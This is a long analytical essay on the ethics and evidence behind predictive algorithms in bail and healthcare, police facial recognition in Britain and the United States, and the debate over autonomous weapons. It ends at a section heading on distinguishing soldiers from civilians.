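An accurate prediction can still lead to a bad decision. A judge who sets a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. A risk score also doesn't show which response would help. Reminders reduce the number of defendants who miss their court dates, but a court that considers only whom to jail will not discover this.

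ImpactPro predicts the wrong target, using healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. Black patients often have less access to care, so their treatment costs less than that of equally ill white patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how much care Black patients need.

**Unrepresentative data.** The Public Safety Assessment, another tool for pretrial decisions, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. The tool's thresholds are wrong for these places, and courts there detain too many people.

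Crime is hard to predict because people sometimes act on impulse and no file can include what will happen to them next year. COMPAS has access to 137 facts about a defendant, but a simple formula using two of them predicts nearly as well. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis performed much worse in hospitals than the company had claimed.

Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the COMPAS risk-assessment tool had flagged Black defendants at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Better code can't remove this kind of gap without creating another. Suppose that, in each of two groups of 1,000 people, a tool flags 60 per cent of those whom the police will later re-arrest, and 60 per cent of its flags are right. If the police re-arrest 500 people in the first group, the tool wrongly flags 200 of the other 500, or 40 per cent. If they re-arrest 300 in the second group, it wrongly flags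 120 of the other 700, or 17 per cent. People who are not re-arrested are therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the tool's flags are equally accurate in both.

Some automated systems give people no way to contest a decision. Meaningful appeals require explanations and staff, which use up the savings automation was meant to bring. A fault in the Allegheny tool produced wrong scores for some families, who couldn't correct the scores because they didn't know about them. The lack of redress also caused much of the harm in the Dutch benefits scandal.

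People can change their behavior to game a system that scores them. American transplant officials considered allocating kidneys by how long each patient was predicted to live after a transplant. This would have favored patients whose kidneys failed young, weakening the incentive for people to look after their kidneys. The proposal was rejected partly for this reason.

Wang and colleagues report that all seven objections apply to all eight systems. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that anyone who wants to use such a system must first show how it avoids these flaws. They wrote a rubric of 27 questions for this purpose, with two to five on each flaw. At present, they say, civil society has to prove repeatedly that such systems do harm.

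Their evidence is uneven. In the February 2023 draft, 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, including all seven for Velogica. The team fairly attributes this to secretive companies and a lack of research, but a system that nobody has checked has not been shown to fail. The objections are also not a neutral sample, because the team picked critiques that challenged the developers' claims, according to *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, a short account of the project. Some of the flaws also affect human decisions. For example, the arithmetic of unequal errors applies equally to a judge who sorts defendants into risky and safe.

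Wang and colleagues accept that a travel agency may predict who wants a holiday and send them advertisements. They demand more justification when a government decides, when people can't go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no such system, would do other serious harm.

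### Why most flags can be wrong

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software manages patient records in many American hospitals, told customers that its sepsis prediction tool had an AUC ("area under the curve") between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis than to one who won't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

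In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan measured an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) supports that result. It combined three studies from 11 sites and got an AUC of 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis prediction tool in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. So the original's failure, which Wang and colleagues cite as evidence of a limit to prediction, was at least partly due to poor engineering. Sepsis was also an odd example for them to choose, since it is a biological outcome and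 their claim is about social ones. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

Even so, most of the rebuilt tool's flags were wrong, because few patients get sepsis. The share of flags that are right depends on three numbers:

- the base rate *p*, the share of patients who develop sepsis
- the sensitivity *s*, the share of those patients whom the tool flags
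- the specificity *c*, the share of the other patients whom it correctly leaves alone

The formula is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). At the University of Michigan the base rate was 4.1 per cent, and at the threshold that Wong and colleagues used, the sensitivity was 60 per cent and the specificity 83 per cent. For 10,000 patients this gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
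| Develop sepsis | 246 | 164 | 410 |
| Do not | 1,630 | 7,960 | 9,590 |
| Total | 1,876 | 8,124 | 10,000 |

Only 246 of the 1,876 flags (13 per cent) are right. If half the patients had sepsis, 78 per cent of the same tool's flags would be right. The specificity would have to rise from 83 to about 97 per cent for half the flags to be right at Michigan's base rate, with the same sensitivity.

A higher AUC doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. The tool ranked patients best at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with an AUC of 0.92, but only 20 per cent of its flags there were right. At Oregon Health & Science University the AUC was lower, at 0.85, but 26 per cent of flags were right because sepsis was more than three times as common. These figures count each hospital visit once, but the tool produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within four hours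 of each high score, it did so in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases.

A hospital may reasonably accept frequent false alarms when a nurse loses only a few minutes checking each patient, though staff learn to ignore alarms that are wrong too often. The same error rate is much harder to accept when a flagged person loses their liberty or is denied an operation. Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal by Jon Kleinberg and others to predict which patients would die within a year of a hip or knee replacement and to operate on healthier people instead. Turning away the riskiest tenth would have avoided 10,512 futile operations, but also postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, about four in five of those turned away.

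### Are human deciders worse?

Courts, employers and welfare offices will make these decisions with or without software. If people make worse decisions than models do, removing the models does harm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known evidence that people do worse. It compared a machine-learning model with New York City judges deciding which defendants to jail before trial.

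The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues could get round this because cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was on record. They then had the model select the riskiest of them to jail, until the share jailed matched a stricter judge's. Since both kinds of judge had seen similar defendants, the researchers could compare the crime under the model's choices with the crime under the stricter judges'.

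In one simulation in "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions", the model could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. It could do so while also reducing racial disparities. These are large gains, and a critic who wants judges to decide unaided has to explain why thousands of people should stay in jail as a result.

Leaving the final decision to a person may not help much. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who could override an algorithm's advice on bail, and found that 90 per cent did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better, and according to Narayanan they seem to have used information that the algorithm lacked.

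One weakness of the objection is that officials could use a simple published rule instead of a machine or an unaided judge. Wang and colleagues cite research in which well-designed formulas, simple enough to work out by hand, matched machine learning on a range of tasks. They also cite a finding that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A short formula could therefore capture much of machine learning's advantage over judges, and a defendant could check it. For scarce college places, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They also admire the early American rules for Covid vaccines, which put people into broad groups, such as older people and health workers. The public could understand those rules and argue about them.

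### From predictions to outcomes

The New York figures also come from a simulation in which everyone does what the model recommends. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that a prediction tool is a change of policy, so its users should judge it by what happens to people after its adoption. All four researchers who wrote *Against Predictive Optimization* also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent check on their work, but it is more constructive.

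Testing a risk score on its own would not reveal how judges respond to it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they didn't. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 50 per cent. Albright thinks this was because judges who followed the recommendation would look less culpable if the defendant later committed a violent crime. After Kentucky introduced risk scores, leniency increased more among judges in mostly white rural counties than among judges in racially mixed cities. White defendants therefore gained more overall, although Black and white defendants within the same county gained about equally.

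Such tools have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues report a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising based on student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts seems to have had little or no effect. In a trial of software that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the advice. New Jersey's pretrial detention fell by 67 per cent after courts began using risk scores, but Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms introduced at the same time.

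Liu and colleagues want a tool's users to compare its results with what the organisation would have done without it, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". They would also count the cost of buying and running the tool, since that money could have paid for more caseworkers or housing. This seems the right comparison. It requires developers to show more than a good AUC, and critics to show that the tool's flaws are worse than those of the existing procedure.

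Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole arrangement of rules, officials, appeals and software that decides what happens to a person. Researchers can equalise a tool's error rates while the court that uses it still jails people for crimes they haven't committed. Narayanan considers the question of which systems should exist vital but "somewhat blunt", and would like more work on how to design these arrangements well.

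For bail, this means asking how dangerous someone must be before the state may jail them. Kleinberg and colleagues leave that to judges and society, and argue that their model would improve on current practice whatever threshold they choose. Narayanan counters with a study by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. The answers implied that even short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people that dangerous. Survey answers about hypothetical jail terms are a rough guide, and another method might put the threshold lower. But if the answers are roughly right, judges and the model both select people for jail who should not be there, even if the model predicts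 risk better.

Human deciders may do worse than a flawed predictive tool, so a tool's flaws alone can't settle whether to use it. This weakens the presumption against predictive optimization but doesn't overturn it. Someone who wants to use a tool can overcome the presumption by showing in a trial that it leaves people better off, as the advisers at Georgia State did. Requiring such a trial is reasonable when someone could lose their freedom, their child or their income because of a prediction. The requirement is harder to justify for a tool like Hello Baby, because years of testing would leave some families without help.

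## Can facial recognition be wrong to use even when it works?

Most of the systems in the last section predict what people will do, and many do it badly. Facial recognition has the easier task of judging whether two pictures show the same person, and the best systems now do this very well. That makes it a good test of whether people can reasonably object to a system that works.

### Matching, searching and scanning

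The Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v The Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the leading British case on police use, explains that facial recognition software gives each pair of faces a similarity score. The user chooses the score at which a pair counts as a match. A low threshold produces more false matches, and a high one makes the software miss more of the people the police are looking for.

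One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored picture, as a phone or a passport gate does. The person in front of the camera usually wants the match to succeed.

In a retrospective search, the police compare a picture of someone they can't identify, perhaps from a shop's security camera, with a database that may hold millions of faces. The software returns the closest matches, all of whom are innocent if the culprit isn't in the database.

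In live scanning, cameras capture everyone who walks past, and the software compares each face with a watchlist. When it finds a match, an operator looks at the two pictures and may ask officers nearby to stop the person. South Wales Police, the force in the Bridges case, could scan 50 faces a second. It scanned about 500,000 faces in some 50 deployments, nearly all belonging to people it did not suspect of anything.

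### The argument for a complete ban

The best-known argument for banning facial recognition comes from the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, who called for a total ban in 2018. *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (Stark, 2019) agrees and compares the technology to plutonium, which has a few tightly controlled uses and is too toxic for anything else. *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (Selinger and Hartzog, 2020) focuses on the police. Selinger and Hartzog's argument has several premises, and someone can accept some of them without the rest.

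**People can't easily hide or change their faces.** The police can photograph faces from a distance, in crowds and without anyone's cooperation, and a person who covers their face looks more suspicious than one who wears gloves to hide their fingerprints. *We're banning facial recognition. We're missing the point* (The New York Times, 2020) objects that facial recognition is only one way to identify people, and that banning it leaves other surveillance in place. That is true, but protesters can avoid phone tracking by leaving their phones at home, and they have no equally easy way to avoid facial recognition.

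The UK Police Law Blog's *Let's face it* makes a different objection. The police could lawfully post scores of officers with perfect memories at a public event to look out for 800 wanted people, so why not let a computer do it? One answer is that no force could afford to post that many officers on every high street every day. The expense limited the amount of surveillance, and the software removes that limit.

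**The databases already exist.** Selinger and Hartzog report that the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including driving-licence and passport pictures, but held only 145 million fingerprint records. Clearview AI had copied three billion faces from the internet without asking anyone, a practice that European law now forbids. American police could therefore identify almost any face without collecting new data.

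Police can instead run the software against a short list. South Wales Police used watchlists of a few hundred people and immediately deleted the facial data of everyone who didn't match. This is a good reply for live scanning, but not for retrospective searches of licence photographs. It also depends on the list staying short, and the Court of Appeal understood that the force's limit of 2,000 images came from the technology, not from any principle.

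Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that harmless uses get people accustomed to the technology, which makes mass surveillance easier to introduce. Stark makes a similar argument about cartoon filters on phones. This part of the argument looks weak, because San Francisco and Boston banned police use of facial recognition when people there were already unlocking phones with their faces.

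There is better evidence that one *government* use leads to another. This spread of a system beyond its approved use is called function creep. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, EPIC (2026), American immigration officers spent the past year using facial recognition to identify people and check their citizenship. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) doesn't let people opt out and keeps the data for 15 years. Few of the people whose licence or visa photos are used this way can have expected it.

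Hartzog argues in *Amazon Needs to Stop Providing Facial Recognition Tech for the Government* that the technology is too dangerous for regulation to protect people adequately. Donath (2018), in *You Are Entering an Ephemeral Bio-allowed Data Capture Zone*, would rather regulate what a technology can do than ban it by name, since rules about capabilities would also cover whatever comes after facial recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, supports a ban on government use but not on private use. It wants companies to get people's consent first and people to be able to sue, as Illinois has allowed for more than a decade. Consent can work in a shop if customers can refuse and still buy things, but it can't work for police cameras on a public street.

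Selinger and Hartzog think perfectly accurate facial recognition might be more dangerous, because people in power would want to use it more often. They cite reports that police used facial recognition to find and arrest people protesting the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man who died in police custody in Baltimore. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police jailed for almost 30 hours after a false match, has said his daughters' faces shouldn't be in a government database even if the system is accurate.

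Greater accuracy also helps the police find a wanted rapist. Because it increases both the benefits and the harms of facial recognition, neither accuracy nor its appeal to a dictator is enough to decide whether a use should be permitted.

Stark argues that turning faces into numbers is racist in itself. On this view, systems for classifying bodies have always served to define races and rank them, and even a technically perfect system would be "irredeemably discriminatory". A witness in the Canadian parliament called the technology a tool that people can use to help or to harm (openparliament.ca, 2022).

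This seems the least convincing of the premises. Software can check that a face belongs to a phone's owner without classifying anyone by race, and fingerprint matching turns bodies into numbers too. Even Stark would allow tightly regulated devices that help people with poor sight, which implies the benefits can outweigh the harm.

Together, the premises strongly support banning the police from searching everybody's licence photographs or recording who attends a protest, but only weakly support banning facial recognition at passport gates. Live scanning for a short list of wanted people is harder to judge, and Britain has tried it more openly than most countries.

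### What the police have to show for it

The case for regulated use depends on results like those in the table. The London-wide figures come from the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Croydon figures, from an area where the Metropolitan Police (the Met) put cameras on lampposts, come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The last row is from Carter's *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (2026).

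| Live scanning | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 | 962 |
| Met in Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| British Transport Police in London, reported September 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

These error rates are very low. If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, at most about 1 per cent of the Met's alerts that year were wrong, whereas most of the sepsis tool's flags were wrong even after Epic rebuilt it. Because the software so seldom mistakes a passer-by for someone on the list, it can find the few wanted people in a crowd without giving officers many false alarms. In Sussex, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct. But the figures come from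 the police, and a count of false alerts doesn't include the wanted people the cameras missed.

The benefits are harder to judge. More than a quarter of the Met's 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including rape suspects. The Home Office says crime in Croydon fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before, but without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the cameras. Supporters often mention missing people, and the Met's policy allows scanning to find them, but the Home Office's announcement gives only the number of arrests, not the number of missing people found.

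The railway trial was about as accurate as the Croydon trial but caught nobody, so accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee a benefit. The benefit also depends on whether anyone on the watchlist passes the cameras.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met called the imbalance "not statistically significant" because the sample was so small. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people who passed the cameras were Black. Chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5 per cent of the time if half were Black, but only about once in 2,400 times if a quarter were. The cause makes no difference to the person the police stop, but it might be the watchlist rather than the software, since a list with many Black faces on it gives Black passers-by more chances to resemble someone.

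Correct alerts can also cause disagreements that better software can't resolve. According to the Home Office, police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions. The other 79 may all have been correct matches. Some people will think the seven arrests justify those stops, and others will think that people who are obeying the law should be able to go to a carnival without the police stopping them.

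### Wrongful arrests

Most of the known wrongful arrests in the United States followed retrospective searches, so the figures for live scanning are of little use for assessing them. Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020, some months after wrongly arresting Michael Oliver. By January 2025, the Washington Post had counted at least eight such arrests. Mills (2026) reports in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* that the American Civil Liberties Union filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests, in Maryland in April 2026 and in Florida in June.

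Large databases cause part of the problem. If the software wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs will return about ten innocent people, all of whom look a lot like the suspect. An officer who treats one of them as identified, or shows the picture to a witness who then agrees, can easily arrest the wrong person. Police can also search with unsuitable pictures. Selinger and Hartzog mention a case in which officers had no usable photograph of a suspect, so they used one of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom the suspect was said to resemble.

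Facial recognition products also differ a lot. In 2019 NIST found that many of the algorithms it tested produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and East Asian faces as for white ones. Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported in December 2025 that, at one setting in its tests, the algorithm British police used for retrospective searches gave false matches for 5.5 per cent of Black people and 0.04 per cent of white people. The Home Office says that it has since tested a replacement, which it describes as highly accurate and unbiased, and that forces can start using it in 2027.

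That should prevent some wrongful arrests. A rule against arresting anyone based on a match alone would prevent more, and would also work with the old software.

### Was it proportionate to scan Edward Bridges?

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued South Wales Police over two deployments of facial recognition, one on a shopping street in December 2017 and the other outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. The software had worked in his case. He wasn't on a watchlist, no officer spoke to him, and the software would have deleted his facial data almost at once.

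British courts apply a proportionality test much like the one in the SyRI case. Bridges contested only the last part, which requires the measure to strike a fair balance between the individual and the community.

On the shopping street, the cameras ran for eight hours and compared passers-by with lists totalling 919 people. They produced ten alerts, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests. At the exhibition, the only alert correctly identified someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event the year before. A lower court had found these uses fair because the police used the cameras openly, briefly and in a small area, to look for particular people.

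Bridges's lawyers replied that the judges should have counted the effect on everybody who walked past the cameras. The Court of Appeal disagreed, saying that the effect on each person was negligible and that a negligible effect "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

This is the least persuasive part of the judgment. Selinger and Hartzog worry that people in general will lose the ability to go about in public without the state knowing who they are. Many scans together could cause that loss even though each one barely affects the passer-by, so a court that looks at only one scan at a time will never find the harm. The judges did say that it might be right to weigh the effect on everyone if somebody challenged a general policy, whereas Bridges had complained about two particular days.

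Bridges won on three other grounds. The force had no clear rules on whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras, so the scanning lacked an adequate legal basis. In its data protection assessment, the force wrongly assumed that the scanning did not infringe anyone's right to privacy. It had also never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The court held that public bodies have a duty to do this, although it saw no clear evidence that this software was biased.

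As with SyRI, the ruling against the government side showed how it could win a later case. The Met wrote a policy with clearer rules, and in April 2026 it won *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026) in the High Court of Justice. The policy allows live scanning in crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and important sites, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be nearby. The Met divides London into hexagons and treats those in the top quarter for crime within each local command as hotspots, according to Page's *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (2026).

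Shaun Thompson, one of the claimants, is a Black community worker. Officers stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024 after the software matched him to his brother, and they threatened to arrest him when he wouldn't give his fingerprints. The other claimant, Silkie Carlo, runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch and says she stays away from protests where the police are scanning. They argued that the policy left officers too much discretion, but not that it was disproportionate, so the judges didn't rule on proportionality. Thompson intends to appeal.

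The two judgments therefore leave open whether a city may scan its residents routinely. The Bridges court relied on the short duration and small area of the scanning, so its reasoning gives less support to cameras that stay on lampposts for months. The High Court declined to consider permanent cameras, calling the question speculation. Two months later, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported that the Met would put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

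In November 2026 the government announced that it would write the rules on police facial recognition into law. Under the Home Office's plan, the police could use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area, and an independent watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The first condition won't restrict the police much in central London, where wanted people could be present on any day. The government is also tripling the number of vans with live cameras. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) extends the powers to other public bodies.

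William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He also expects facial recognition to spread to ordinary camera networks, officers' body cameras and drones. Setting limits on that spread would be much easier now than after the police have bought the equipment.

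### Have the American bans held?

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition. By August 2020, Selinger and Hartzog had listed a dozen more, in California, Massachusetts and Maine. Three states had also barred police from using it with body cameras, and several large companies had stopped or paused sales to the police. These restrictions probably peaked around then. California's body-camera ban was temporary and expired at the start of 2023.

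New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020. Killings then rose, and in July 2022 the city council voted to let the police use it to search for suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025 The Washington Post reported that Project NOLA, a private non-profit group, had been scanning passers-by with more than 200 cameras and sending live alerts to officers' phones, although the city's rules allowed searches only for particular suspects. The police chief had paused the alerts the month before the report. Live scanning had begun less than three years after the ban, without a vote to allow it.

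In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the state legislature approved. A year later the legislature approved it for a list of purposes, on condition that the software scored at least 98 per cent in NIST's tests and that nobody used it to track people in real time. If the danger is that the software identifies people correctly, the accuracy requirement doesn't reduce it, though the ban on real-time tracking does help.

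In other cities the bans stayed in force, but officers got around them. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that police in Austin had obtained results from at least 13 searches by police in Leander, a nearby town with no ban. San Francisco's police had asked other agencies for at least five searches since 2019, none of which produced a match. The department said it had not authorised these requests and that they broke the city's rules, but it faced no consequences.

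Several features of these bans made evasion easy.

- **They stopped at the city limits.** The neighbouring force kept its software, so an officer needed only a colleague willing to run a photograph.
- **Nobody had to record or publish the requests.** They became public because reporters obtained police documents.
- **Breaking the rule cost nothing.** San Francisco's ban already covered information from other people's systems, so better wording alone would not have stopped its officers.
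- **They left private cameras alone.** Project NOLA could do what the New Orleans police could not.

Private systems also matter because their owners may use them against people the police have no interest in. In 2022 the owner of Madison Square Garden used facial recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing it. New York City requires businesses to post a sign if they collect facial recognition data, and since 2023 members of its council have introduced bills to stop shops and venues from identifying customers by their faces. Fight for the Future's *Fight endorses ICE Out of Our Faces Act* (2026) claims that footage from private cameras also reaches immigration officers. If so, a rule for venues would also protect people from the government.

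Bills now before Congress would fix some of these faults. Democratic lawmakers reintroduced the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act on 25 September 2026. It would stop federal agencies from using the technology unless Congress explicitly authorised it (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Mills adds that states would have to pass matching bans to keep certain federal grants, which would address the problem of neighbouring forces, at least in states that want the money. The bill's chances don't look good, because earlier versions failed. Biometric Update's *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium* describes its return in 2021.

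A narrower bill from February 2026, the ICE Out of Our Faces Act, applies only to immigration officers but seems better designed. Ars Technica's *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use* (2026) quotes a clause that forbids officers to use information from a system "operated by another entity", which covers both the neighbouring force and the shop camera. The Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026) says agencies would have to delete the data they hold, and individuals and state attorneys general could sue for penalties. San Francisco had a similar clause on information from other entities' systems, but no consequence for ignoring it. The right to sue for penalties would add one, provided people can find out that an officer searched for them.

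## Should weapons that choose their own targets be allowed?

A police officer compares the two pictures in a facial recognition match before stopping anyone, but an autonomous weapon acts on its own match, often with fatal results. Weapons therefore raise a question that hardly came up with facial recognition: whether people should keep making some decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

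### Finding, selecting and attacking

An attack has three steps: finding possible targets, selecting one, and attacking it. Machines have long done parts of this. Radar finds aircraft, and a guided missile steers itself towards the one the pilot has picked. Under most definitions, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it carries out all three steps without a person approving the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said in its 2021 position that such a weapon fires when its sensors detect something that fits a stored "target profile". The person who switched it on doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when.

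On many warships, the last defence against an incoming missile is a gun such as the American Phalanx. Its radar picks out fast objects heading for the ship, and in automatic mode the gun opens fire by itself. The crew may have only seconds, so if a sailor had to approve each shot, the gun would often fire too late. Navies have used the Phalanx since about 1980, and hardly anyone wants to ban it, although it makes mistakes. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, though both crew members survived.

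A loitering drone circles over an area until it has a target, then dives into the target and explodes. The Israeli Harpy homes in on radar signals. Its users choose the area, and the drone picks which radar to attack. With other loitering drones, an operator watches the video, picks the target and orders the attack.

Whether these weapons count as autonomous depends on whose definition one uses.

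| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy | Drone whose operator picks the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross, 2021: selects targets and applies force without human intervention | Yes | Yes | No |
| China, 2018: among other things, nobody can stop it and it extends its own abilities by learning | No | No | No |
| British Ministry of Defence, 2011: understands the intent behind its orders | No | No | No |

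In 2018 China said it favoured banning the use of autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would not have covered any weapon an army was likely to want. The Red Cross definition is broader, and a complete ban based on it would prohibit the automatic guns already used on ships.

Diplomats have been working on a common definition in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, even if a person set the parameters. That includes the Phalanx and the Harpy. The group adopted a final version in September 2026. It leaves out cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site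 日本時事新聞.

This exclusion makes sense, but it will cause disputes. Suppose an operator gives a drone a picture of a particular missile launcher and lets it search for three hours. The operator has chosen the target but not when to strike, and the launcher may be parked beside a school by the time the drone finds it. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce the distinction, because a software setting might determine whether the same drone waits for an operator's order or attacks without one.

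### Can anyone answer for what the weapon does?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known argument about responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks whom a court should try for it. The argument has four premises:

1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
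2. The programmers can't answer for this attack if they warned the buyer that the weapon would sometimes choose badly.
3. The commander can't, because the weapon chose the target and nobody could have predicted its choice.
4. The machine can't, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment.

Sparrow concludes that using a weapon that chooses its own targets is wrong, and compares it to using child soldiers, who also act on their own without being fully responsible for what they do.

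The premise that the commander can't fairly be held responsible looks the weakest. If tests show that a weapon is predictable, a commander who uses it knows roughly what it will do and can answer for that. If nobody can predict what it will do, the commander can still answer for launching it despite that. Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers supports this, since courts do convict the adults who send children to fight.

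The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller disputed the first premise in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) with the example of a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand all but very rare conditions, and if it meets a reasonable standard and still collapses in a freak storm, the deaths may be nobody's fault. Wars already include such deaths. If a weapon kills the wrong people less often than a reasonable limit allows, some of those deaths may be nobody's fault either. But somebody would have to set the limit, and the people most at risk from the weapon live in the country it is used against.

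The problem that remains from Sparrow's argument is mostly legal. War crimes usually require intent or knowledge, so a commander who was careless in trusting a weapon may escape conviction. The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay for the damage their autonomous weapons do, whether or not anyone committed a crime. The GGE on LAWS draft says responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and would require states to investigate incidents. These rules are sensible and would allow armies to keep the weapons.

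### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a killing is lawful only if a person has considered whether that particular killing is justified. He argues that a machine can't do this because it only checks whether its sensor readings fit a profile, and that people therefore have a duty not to hand the decision over to it. He compares the decision to a trial, which would be unfair if a machine reached the verdict, even if the verdict were correct.

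Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, called in 2013 for national moratoria on autonomous weapons until states agreed on rules. In later work he emphasised dignity, arguing that a machine treats the person it kills as an object to be processed and that the victim has no chance to appeal to anyone's mercy. On this view, killing by machine wrongs even an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully kill.

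The best reply is that much of modern war already fails this test. A gunner who shells a map reference 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there and can't hear anyone beg for mercy. Soldiers who do see their victims sometimes kill them out of hatred or revenge, which doesn't seem to respect anyone's dignity. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has also decided to kill, but has chosen a kind of target rather than a particular person.

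Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner chooses where and when to fire, and could hold fire on hearing that a family had moved in. That difference is real, but it concerns control more than dignity. It also doesn't help their case if the machine would kill fewer civilians. Someone who relies on dignity alone then has to tell the families of the additional people killed that it was better for a human to make the mistake. Many people still feel strongly that a machine should not decide who dies, and test results cannot refute that moral conviction.

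### Can it tell a soldier from a civilian?

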